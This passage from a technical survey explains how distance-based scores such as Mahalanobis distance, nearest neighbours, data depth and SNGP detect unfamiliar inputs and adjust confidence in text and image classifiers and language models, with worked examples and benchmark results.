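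It also has some of that rule's problems. In the smaller RoBERTa model, which has 768 dimensions, about 95% of texts that follow the Gaussian score between 690 and 846. An input exactly at the mean scores zero and so counts as the most familiar, like the run of 100 heads in the coin example. Le Lan and Dinh's objection about how the data are represented also applies, because hidden states are continuous. Rotating or stretching the space leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged, but nonlinear changes, such as those between one layer and the next, can alter how inputs rank by familiarity.

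### One centre for each class

When the reference set has labels, a developer can fit a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this for image classifiers. They measured every image's deviation from its own class mean, computed one covariance $\Sigma$ from all these deviations, and scored a new input by its distance to the nearest class:

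$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

Class means matter most when novel inputs resemble familiar ones, because a single mean can fall in a gap between classes where there are no familiar inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. Fitting one Gaussian to all the familiar images gave an AUROC of 52.9%, while using class means with a shared covariance gave about 75%.

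Lee and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect distance to catch what confidence misses. Suppose every class is Gaussian with the same covariance and all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{-M_c(z)/2}}{\sum_j e^{-M_j(z)/2}}, \qquad M_c(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, like the logits of a softmax classifier. The cancelled term grows fastest as $z$ moves away from all the classes. In one dimension, with a variance of 1 and class centres at −1 and 1, an input at 1 gets 88% confidence and a squared distance of 0 from the nearest centre, while an input at 5 gets 99.995% confidence and a squared distance of 16.

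The derivation shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian classes. Lee and colleagues claimed only that its features might be Gaussian within each class. As evidence, they showed that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This suggests that the means are in sensible places, but a detector depends on where the edges of each class lie, and classification accuracy is weak evidence of that.

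Their results were also less clear-cut than the theory suggests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, the distance at the last layer had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence and 96.7% for Liang and colleagues' method. The distance reached 99.1% after they shifted each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and took a weighted sum of distances over all layers. According to *Igeood* (2022), the regression that sets the weights is trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune their method on familiar data alone.

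### Subtracting a background distance

For the relative Mahalanobis distance, Ren, Fort and colleagues fitted one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the familiar data without regard to class, and subtracted the distance to it:

$$R(z) = \min_c M_c(z) - M_0(z).$$

In the two-dimensional example, let the background have the same mean as the familiar data and a covariance of diag(4, 4). The point (3, 0) scores 2.25 against both distributions, so its relative score is 0. The point (0, 1.5) scores 9 against the familiar data and $2.25/4 \approx 0.56$ against the background, for a relative score of about 8.4. The logarithm of the background density over the familiar density is half the relative score plus a constant, which here is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/16) = -1.39$. The familiar Gaussian is therefore four times as dense as the background at the first point and about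 1/17 as dense at the second.

The correction matters because $M$ sums contributions from every dimension, and most dimensions may be unrelated to novelty. Ren and colleagues examined the distance direction by direction, with CIFAR-100 images as the familiar inputs and CIFAR-10 images as the novel ones. The novel images were further away than the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the greatest variance. In the remaining directions the two groups were about equally far away, yet those directions contributed much of the total distance.

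They also simulated the problem with two classes in 1,024 dimensions. Only the first dimension distinguished the classes, whose centres were at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Novel inputs were at −3 and 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest centre. That adds 64 to the squared distance, but the other 1,023 dimensions give the squared distance a standard deviation of about 45 among familiar inputs. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83%, and the relative distance had 100%, because the class and background Gaussians are nearly identical in the uninformative dimensions, so the contributions of those dimensions cancel.

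| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Network | Distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Known and new classes of bacteria | Trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CLINC requests | Pretrained BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% | n/a |
| CLINC requests | Fine-tuned BERT | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The relative distance helped most when the network had not been adapted to the task, and fine-tuning removed the difference between the two distances on CLINC. Both distances in the last row, like Podolskiy and colleagues' detector, did much better than the likelihood ratio from Llama-2, but confidence scored within a point of them.

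The bacteria benchmark is a counterexample to the claim that distances between hidden states track novelty better than token probabilities. In 2019, the likelihood ratio from two small language models reached 75.5% on it, and raw likelihood reached 62.6%. The relative distance later reached 72.0% with a BERT-style model pretrained on DNA and then fine-tuned. The networks differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but the classifier's hidden states seem to have lost information that a model of the raw sequence kept.

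### Neighbours and angles

A Gaussian may describe the hidden states poorly. Suppose familiar inputs lie evenly on a circle of radius 2. Their mean is at the centre and their covariance is diag(2, 2), so every familiar input has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2. An input at the centre, where there are no familiar inputs, has a distance of 0 and would be judged more familiar than any of them.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on an image network and found that the hidden states of each class were not normally distributed. Their method instead stores the hidden states of the training examples, scales each to length 1, and uses the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour as the unfamiliarity score. It makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar data but needs enough examples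 to cover it. With $k = 1$, a single film review accidentally included in the flight-booking logs would make all similar reviews look familiar, and a larger $k$ would prevent this. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. But Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets of novel images, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%). Its average was worse because it did badly on the other two. For example, it accepted 83.5% of photographs of places as familiar, compared with 47.8% for nearest neighbours. In this test, dropping the Gaussian assumption therefore helped mainly by avoiding the worst failures.

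Scaling every vector to length 1 links nearest neighbours to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For unit vectors,

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b),$$

so ranking inputs by their distance to the single nearest neighbour is the same as ranking them by their highest cosine similarity to any training example. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, credit this cosine score for text to a 2021 paper by Zhou, Liu and Chen. It treats (3, 0) and (0.3, 0) as identical, so it assumes that a hidden state's length says nothing about novelty. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it also gives every direction equal weight, however much familiar texts vary along it.

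Ignoring length can help Mahalanobis distance as well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two image models with accuracies of 87.1% and 84.5%. With Mahalanobis distance on a set of novel images, the more accurate model had an FPR95 of 58.2% and the other 31.3%. The lengths of the more accurate model's hidden states varied far more, both within and between classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would produce. Short vectors got low distances whether or not they came from familiar images. Images of a single colour often produce short vectors, and Müller and Hein say this is why Mahalanobis detectors often miss them. Likelihood models also missed such images.

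Their remedy is to scale every hidden state to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. This roughly halved the mismatch between the classes' covariances in the more accurate model and left it unchanged in the other, which already fitted the assumptions well. In their tests on 44 image models, scaling consistently improved detection, but they didn't test language models.

### Which layers

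Researchers usually measure distance at the last layer, but fine-tuning shapes that layer most directly for the task. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared ways of pooling hidden states in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film-review sentences. It used newsgroup posts as the unfamiliar text and Mahalanobis distance as the score.

| Tokens | Layers | AUROC |
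|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Last | 90.5% |
| Average of all tokens | Last | 93.2% |
| Start marker | Average of all layers | 94.3% |
| Average of all tokens | Average of all layers | 99.99% |

Averaged over four reference sets, the last option raised the AUROC from 96.7% to 99.3%. Almost all of the gain came from detecting background shift. The AUROC for separating film-review sentences from full film reviews rose from 69.9% to 97.6%, but it rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% for new news topics and from 97.6% to 97.9% for CLINC.

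The paper also reports results from small classifiers trained to predict properties of a sentence from its pooled vector. They could identify which length range a sentence fell into 48.6% of the time from the last layer's start marker and 91.3% of the time from the average of all tokens and layers. This fits poorly with the claim that hidden states work because they discard surface detail, since the better detector used vectors that kept more of it. It also means the improved score will flag full film reviews, even though a film-review classifier might handle them well.

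Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, also averaged the layers, but they replaced Mahalanobis distance with a data depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud of points. Their version, the integrated rank-weighted depth, projects the cloud and the new point onto a random direction $u_k$, finds the share of the cloud on each side of the point, and takes the smaller share. It then averages over $K$ directions:

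$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\{F_k(z),\, 1 - F_k(z)\},$$

where $F_k(z)$ is the share of familiar vectors whose projection on $u_k$ is no greater than that of $z$. If the shares below a point in three directions are 30%, 98% and 100%, the smaller shares are 30%, 2% and 0%, and the depth is about 0.11. A low depth means an unfamiliar input. The score uses only ranks, so it needs no covariance matrix and a few extreme training examples have little influence on it. On the other hand, once a point is beyond the whole cloud in some direction, moving it further out along that direction changes nothing.

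Colombo and colleagues tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with four reference sets, several random seeds and several stages of fine-tuning, for 1,440 configurations in all.

| Score | Hidden states | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 89.7% |
| Energy | None | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last layer | 93.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average of all layers | 81.2% |
| Data depth | Last layer | 92.6% |
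| Data depth | Average of all layers | 97.0% |

Averaging the layers helped the depth but made Mahalanobis distance much worse, whereas *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that averaging improved it. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged layers are too far from Gaussian. They also compared each input only with the training texts of its predicted class, so each covariance came from fewer examples. That might have mattered as much, but neither paper tests it. The advantage of distance over confidence also depended on the network. With RoBERTa, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (91.7%) was no better than energy (91.7%) and barely better than softmax confidence (91.4%).

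Darrin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the depth score, concluded that the last layer is rarely the best for detecting novel text and that the best layer depends on the kind of novel text. They compute an unfamiliarity score at every layer, rather than averaging the hidden states, and treat the list of scores as a new vector. In a twelve-layer model each text has twelve scores, which an ordinary anomaly detector compares with the lists for the training texts. This can flag a text whose score is unremarkable at each layer if the combination is unusual, for example if its scores are higher in early layers than in late ones when the reverse is true of familiar texts. The printed formulas would compare each training text with itself and give it a perfect cosine similarity at every layer, so the reference lists presumably leave that comparison out.

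They tested the method on about 180 pairs of datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with between 2 and 150 classes. Combining the cosine similarities from every layer using the data depth gave an average AUROC of 99%, compared with 92% for cosine similarity at the last layer alone. It also beat the best single layer chosen with knowledge of the results. However, performance depended on both the distance and the way of combining layers. Averaging Mahalanobis distances over the layers gave 74%, and combining them with the data depth gave 81%, both worse than cosine similarity at the last layer.

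The depth of averaged layers reached 97.0% in the 2022 tests but only 74% on this wider benchmark, below softmax confidence at 83%. A detector's lead on one set of text classification tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on others, and this applies to the 99% result too.

### Which tokens

Averaging a text's token vectors can erase the evidence that the text is novel. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every novel text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to near (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

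Their method starts from the fact that Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along $d$ directions $w_j$:

$$M(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (w_j^\top z - w_j^\top \mu)^2, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j w_j^\top.$$

For each direction $w_j$, the method replaces the plain average of the tokens with a weighted one. The weight of token $h_i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta w_j^\top h_i}$, so tokens that point along $w_j$ count for more. Pooling the tokens of the whole training set in the same way gives the reference value that replaces $w_j^\top \mu$. Setting $\beta$ to zero restores the plain average.

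For $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of a familiar text have products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so their weights are 98.2% and 1.8%. The pooled value is $0.982 \times 2 - 0.018 \times 2 \approx 1.93$, which is also the reference value. Both tokens of a novel text have a product of 0 with $w$, so its pooled value is 0. Its squared distance from the reference value is about 3.7, while that of a familiar text is close to 0. The method learns the directions from familiar texts by making their distances small, while a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

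Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The scores below use the hidden states of the input.

| Novel input | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 69.0% | 54.3% | 97.5% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 86.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Reddit posts | 98.6% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Casual dialogues | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

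All three methods detected dialogues and Reddit posts well, so the method's advantage was mostly on news from other publishers. The perplexity of the model's summaries was a far worse detector, with an average AUROC of 63.8%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles its AUROC was 41.7%, which means it tended to rank these articles as more familiar than the familiar inputs.

Distance did not have this lead in English-to-French translation. Over eight kinds of novel text, the average AUROC was 71.0% for Mahalanobis distance on the input, 72.3% for the perplexity of the translation and 77.4% for attention pooling on the output. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence leaves little choice of wording, so high perplexity in translation is more likely to reflect a lack of training data. An article can have many good summaries, which raises perplexity even when the article is familiar. Other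 researchers use distances for individual tokens to predict errors in the model's answers, which is a different goal from detecting novel inputs.

### What the scores cost

These scores all require a network's hidden states, so a developer who can't access those of a commercial model can run the input through a separate open model instead. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this with SentenceBERT, a model trained to produce sentence vectors. Without fine-tuning on the reference set, SentenceBERT had an average false-alarm rate of 11.5%, compared with 17.4% for the last-layer start marker of the fine-tuned classifier. Averaging all of that classifier's tokens and layers lowered its rate to 3.1%. Distances in a separate network can show whether an input resembles the reference set, but they don't measure how well the answering model represents the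 input.

The developer also has to store statistics about the reference set. Suppose the flight-booking system grows to 150 intents with 100 example requests each, and its hidden states have 768 numbers. Storing the class means and one shared covariance matrix takes about 700,000 numbers, while storing every example for a nearest-neighbour search takes 11.5 million. A separate covariance matrix for each intent would take 88 million. Computing time is less of a problem than storage. Sun and colleagues cite software that searches billions of stored vectors in milliseconds, and Hofmann and colleagues report that attention pooling is slower than Mahalanobis distance but much faster than running the network itself.

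Estimating a covariance from few examples is harder to work around. With 100 requests for an intent, the estimated covariance has nonzero variance in at most 99 of the 768 directions, so it has no inverse. *Igeood* notes that even a shared covariance matrix often lacks full rank, and the usual fix is a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to any direction in which the sample never varied. If the covariance in the two-dimensional example were diag(4, 0), the point (0, 1.5) would score 0 instead of 9, even though no familiar text varied in that direction. If the estimated variance were 0.0001 instead of zero, the same point would score 22,500. The problem is worse in larger networks. The hidden states of Llama-2 7B have 4,096 numbers, so a covariance fitted to them has nearly 17 million entries and needs more than 4,096 texts to have an inverse.

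## The view that confidence should fall as inputs grow unfamiliar

A developer who adds a distance score to a classifier has two numbers for every input, and they can conflict. The flight-booking system might report 99% confidence in "booking" for the meal-voucher request while its detector flags the same request as unfamiliar. Some researchers think the 99% is itself the mistake, and that unfamiliarity should lower the confidence instead of triggering a separate flag. Software that acts on a classifier's output often reads only the confidence, so it would miss a separate flag. Confidence can also fall by a little or a lot, whereas a flag treats all unfamiliar inputs alike.

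In the earlier example of twenty answers, all at 90% confidence, a function of confidence and familiarity can leave the familiar answers at 90% and lower the unfamiliar ones to 40%, which brings both the ECE and the grouping loss to zero. The four right answers that a flag would have withheld also stay visible to users, but marked as doubtful. However, someone first has to find out that 40% is the right figure.

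### Ambiguity and lack of data

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. A customer who writes "please sort out my Tuesday flight" may want to change it or cancel it, and thousands more requests with the same wording would not settle which. The meal-voucher request is clear, but the system's training data contains nothing like it, and a few labelled examples would help. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. They define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that is high for a previously unseen input and falls when that input is added to the training set.

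The softmax layer handles ambiguity well because training rewards it for matching how often each label occurs. If half of the vague requests were changes and half were cancellations, its best output is 50% for each, which has high entropy. But training does not determine its output for inputs unlike any in the training set. Distance to the reference set detects unfamiliar inputs well and shrinks when similar examples are added, but it cannot show that a request is ambiguous if customers send requests like it every day.

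Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones that could pass for more than one number, and used images of clothing as the novel inputs. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones but took arbitrary values on clothing. The density of the hidden states separated clothing from digits, as long as the network preserved distances reasonably well, but its values for clear and ambiguous digits overlapped.

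They explain the arbitrary entropies by considering several networks trained on the same data. The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big] = \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{average entropy}}.$$

Suppose that every network gives two labels 50% each on one input, while on another input half the networks are 99% sure of the first label and half are 99% sure of the second. The averaged prediction is 50/50 for both inputs, with an entropy of 0.69. For the first input, all of this entropy is present in each network's own prediction. For the second, each network's entropy is only 0.06, and the other 0.64 comes from disagreement between networks. A developer who deploys just one of these networks sees a confident answer to the second input and can't tell that the others disagree.

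Critics dispute whether distance measures a lack of knowledge, though *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures on noisy data, lists Mahalanobis distance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Confusing unfamiliarity with ambiguity can hurt performance in practice. Mukhoti and colleagues let a model choose which digits a person should label next, from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The classifier reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits when the model chose by density, but never passed about 50% when it chose by softmax entropy, because high entropy picks out ambiguous digits, from which the classifier learns little.

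### A network that loses confidence with distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, who are not the group behind the energy score, built the fall in confidence into the network itself. They began by asking what a classifier should report when it knows nothing about the right label. Suppose an opponent sees the forecast and then picks the true label. A forecast of 84%, 11% and 4% invites the opponent to pick the third label, which costs 3.17 under the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label). A forecast of one third each costs 1.10 whatever the opponent does, and no other forecast guarantees so small a loss. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the input is familiar and there are $K$ labels, the best forecast against the worst case is

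$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \pi(x))\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

If the flight-booking system has three labels, is 99% sure of "booking" and estimates a 20% chance that the request is familiar, it should report a confidence of $0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.33$, or about 46%.

This conclusion depends on the opponent. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in a longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, that the uniform forecast is conservative, and that a classifier with a class for trucks may reasonably prefer that class for a pickup truck it was never trained on. Similarly, the rule would give the film-review classifier about 50% confidence on Yelp reviews, where it is right 94% of the time.

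To apply the formula, a network needs a measure of how far an input is from its training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far the hidden state is from the boundary between classes, so it can be high where there are no training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues make two changes to the network and call the result a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP).

The first change keeps the hidden layers from giving a novel input nearly the same representation as a familiar one. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $x + g(x)$, adding a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If each $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as its input does, then $n$ blocks multiply the distance between two inputs by at least $(1-\alpha)^n$ and at most $(1+\alpha)^n$. After each training step, spectral normalization enforces such a limit by rescaling any weight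 matrix that stretches vectors too much. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and twelve blocks, the bounds are 0.28 and 3.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they are 0.0002 and 130, which guarantees very little. But a very small $\alpha$ pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn, so $\alpha$ has to be tuned.

The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its prediction on the similarity between an input and the training examples and also gives a variance for that prediction. The similarity between two hidden states is $e^{-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2/2}$. Suppose there is a single noise-free training example whose logit should be 3. The predicted logit is 1.8 at a distance of 1 from that example and 0.03 at a distance of 3. The variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The real layer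 approximates the Gaussian process with 1,024 random features and estimates its variances in a final pass over the training data.

The 2022 version turns the logits and the variance $v(x)$ into probabilities by dividing the logits by a factor that grows with the variance:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the constant, about 3.14. The factor works like the temperature in temperature scaling, except that each input has its own factor. For two labels with logits of 3 and 1, the factor has the following effect.

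| Variance | Temperature | Logits after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.87 and 0.62 | 78% |
| 13.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 69% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.47 and 0.16 | 58% |

The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The ranking of inputs by confidence can change, which would not happen here with a single temperature for all inputs. An unfamiliar input with logits of 5 and 1 would have 98% confidence under an ordinary softmax, but at a temperature of 2.5 it has 83%, below the familiar input's 88%.

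The scale of the variance determines how quickly the temperature rises. If the variance can't exceed 1, the temperature can't exceed 1.18, and a confidence of 88% falls only to 84% however strange the input is. Most of the fall must then come from the logits shrinking towards zero. Liu, Padhy and colleagues recommend fitting the scale on held-out data from the familiar distribution, but those data don't show how often the network is wrong on inputs far from that distribution.

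They regard distance from the class boundary and distance from the training data as equally important. Distance from the boundary is enough to find ambiguous inputs if every input will resemble the training data. Distance from the training data is needed when inputs are likely to shift and mistakes are costly. Their formula uses both, with distance from the boundary in the logits and distance from the training data in the variance.

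### Out-of-scope requests and corrupted images

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP on text by fine-tuning BERT on CLINC's 150 supported intents. They measured accuracy on supported requests, then used a mixture of supported and unsupported requests to measure calibration and how well the model detected the unsupported ones.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
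| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 2.4 | 89.7% | 10 ms |
| With distance-preserving layers only | 95.4% | 3.7 | 92.2% | 17 ms |
| With Gaussian-process output only | 95.9% | 7.5 | 94.1% | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 1.4 | 96.9% | 17 ms |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary BERTs | 97.5% | 1.3 | 96.4% | 84 ms |

SNGP was about as well calibrated as the ensemble at a fifth of the running time. Each change on its own made calibration worse than in ordinary BERT, so the benefit came from combining them. A request outside all 150 intents has no correct label, and it is unclear from the description of the experiment how answers to such requests count towards the ECE.

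SNGP's gain in detection also depends on the baseline. On CLINC, Liu, Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.9% for SNGP and 89.7% for the ordinary model. In the 2021 work on relative Mahalanobis distance, however, the softmax confidence of a fine-tuned BERT reached 97.0%. The two groups may have trained or tested differently, but SNGP would have no advantage in detection over this stronger baseline.

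The evidence on images is stronger for calibration. Liu, Padhy and colleagues tested classifiers on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, which lowered accuracy from about 80% to 55%. The ordinary network had an ECE of 25.8 points, an ensemble of ten had 14.6, and SNGP had 6.0. But the Gaussian-process output layer alone had 5.9, so the distance-preserving layers did not improve calibration here. They had seemed to help in the 2020 version, where SNGP had an ECE of 11.7 points and the output layer alone had 16.6.

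Even when confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, it can leave out information in the network that would help detect them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel images, SNGP's top probability had an AUROC of 96.0%, while a score that also uses the size of the logits reached 98.4%. On the bacteria benchmark, SNGP raised the AUROC of a classifier's confidence from 64.0% to 67.2%, still well below the likelihood ratio's 75.5%.

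### Keeping density and entropy apart

Mukhoti and colleagues agree that both signals matter, but they object to merging them during training. Because SNGP lowers confidence for distant inputs, a reported 55% could mean that a request is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar. Their method keeps the usual softmax layer and distance-preserving hidden layers. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the hidden states of each class and adds up the Gaussians' densities, weighted by how common each class is. For a new input, the user checks the density first and should not trust the prediction if the density is low. If the density is high, the softmax probabilities are trustworthy, and their entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

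They also explain why the Gaussians should not be used to compute the class probabilities. The best-calibrated classifier maximises the likelihood of the labels given the hidden states, the best density estimate maximises the likelihood of the hidden states, and in general no single set of Gaussians does both. In their simulation with 4% of labels wrong, the Gaussians that fitted the data showed no ambiguity at a point where the labels were noisy.

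Their experiments, like those showing SNGP's gains under corruption, are on images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for softmax entropy, 94.0% for SNGP and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like those in CIFAR-10, density reached 91.3% and SNGP 91.1%. On ImageNet-O, a set of images collected to fool classifiers trained on ImageNet, density raised the AUROC from 50.7% to only 59.4%. A network without residual connections, whose hidden layers could discard distances more freely, reached 51.7%.

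The softmax probabilities don't depend on the density, so recalibrating them doesn't affect the detector, but confidence also doesn't fall as inputs grow unfamiliar. A program that reads only the softmax output will still get 99% for the meal-voucher request unless a developer writes a rule for combining that figure with the density. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, implements the method without a combined score by default. If a user sets it to abstain on the least certain inputs, it falls back on softmax entropy to choose them, without using the density.

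### Recalibration that uses distance

Developers can also adjust a network's confidence after training, without changing the network itself. Ordinary recalibration fits one rule for all inputs, while a distance-based version varies the rule according to how many familiar examples are near an input or how close they are.

There is reason to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs even when every input comes from the reference set. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 504 public image classifiers trained on ImageNet tended to be more overconfident on images with few close neighbours, and that existing recalibration methods did not remove the difference. Similarly, Mistral's calibration on birth dates was worse for obscure people than for well-known ones, though that study measured familiarity by Wikipedia links instead of distance.

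The paper also proposes a calibration error that takes proximity into account, because ordinary ECE can hide the problem, as it did for the twenty answers after recalibration. The proposed correction needs a held-out set at run time to measure each new input's proximity.

*Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) proposes density-aware calibration, which can be added to existing recalibration methods. One comparison reports the loss of twelve image classifiers, where lower is better. Adding density to temperature scaling lowered the loss for nine of them, by 4.0% in one case and by less than 1.2% in the other eight. Adding it to a more flexible version of temperature scaling lowered the loss for all twelve, but adding it to another method raised the loss for nine. These effects were small compared with that of temperature scaling itself, which cut the loss of one CIFAR-10 classifier from 1.45 to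 0.87.

A recalibration rule has to specify how far confidence should fall at each distance, but the reference set provides evidence only for the distances it contains. Beyond them the rule extrapolates, and it could be badly wrong. The accuracy of Arora and colleagues' text classifiers barely changed between film reviews and Yelp reviews, fell sharply from SNLI to RTE and rose from RTE to SNLI, so a rule that always lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs would have suited only one of the three shifts. A developer with labelled answers from the new source could fit the right adjustment, but then ordinary recalibration on that source would work too. Distance helps most when unfamiliar inputs come from many sources and accuracy on them falls with distance in roughly the same way as on labelled examples.

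### A hybrid score for text classification

Some systems only need to decide which inputs to refuse, so they need a good ranking and can do without a probability. Artem Vazhentsev and colleagues designed a hybrid score for this purpose in 2023, for text classification where many inputs are ambiguous. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes it as the state of the art and sets out its three cases. Let $U_A$ be an uncertainty score from the softmax, $U_E$ a density-based unfamiliarity score such as Mahalanobis distance, and $R(u, D)$ the rank of a score among those of a held-out dataset $D$. Then

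$$U(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_A(x), D_{\text{in}}) & \text{familiar and clear,} \\ R(U_A(x), D) & \text{familiar and ambiguous,} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E(x), D) + \alpha\, R(U_A(x), D) & \text{unfamiliar,} \end{cases}$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the familiar part of $D$. The developer chooses the distance beyond which an input is unfamiliar, the softmax uncertainty above which it is ambiguous, and the weight $\alpha$. Ranks are needed because a distance can be in the hundreds while a probability stays below 1.

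The score therefore counts distance only for unfamiliar inputs, since a familiar request slightly further from the centre is not much more likely to be misclassified. Suppose $D$ has ten texts, ranked from the least uncertain (1) to the most (10), and $\alpha$ is 0.3. An ordinary booking request might rank second among the familiar texts and score 2. The vague request about a Tuesday flight might have the second-highest softmax uncertainty and score 9. The meal-voucher request has 99% confidence but the greatest distance, so it ranks 1 on softmax uncertainty and 10 on distance, and scores $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 1 = 7.3$. A system that refuses the two most uncertain requests would refuse the vague one and the one about vouchers. If the system used softmax uncertainty alone, it would accept the voucher request before any other.

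The score jumps at the fixed boundaries. A text whose softmax rank is 1 and whose distance rank is 8 scores about 1 if it falls just inside the familiar region and 5.9 if it falls just outside. Another objection in the 2025 work on medical texts is that some ambiguous familiar texts may be more uncertain than unfamiliar ones near the class boundary. That work instead uses a single formula that weights the squared rank of each score by a function of the other, so a very high rank on either dominates.

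### Distance and probability in generated answers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that, for models that write text, combining perplexity with a distance score picks out good outputs better than perplexity alone when inputs differ from the training data. However, in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) note that density-based scores computed from one vector per text had done worse than trivial baselines at selective generation with large language models, so they use distances for individual tokens instead.

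Vazhentsev and colleagues also changed the reference set, because a general-purpose model's pretraining data are enormous and usually not public, and the model may perform poorly on parts of them. They collect prompts, let the model answer, grade the answers, and keep the hidden states of the tokens in the good ones. The farther the hidden states of a new answer's tokens are from these, the more "unfamiliar" the answer is. This moves the score closer to what confidence is supposed to measure, but it requires graded answers.

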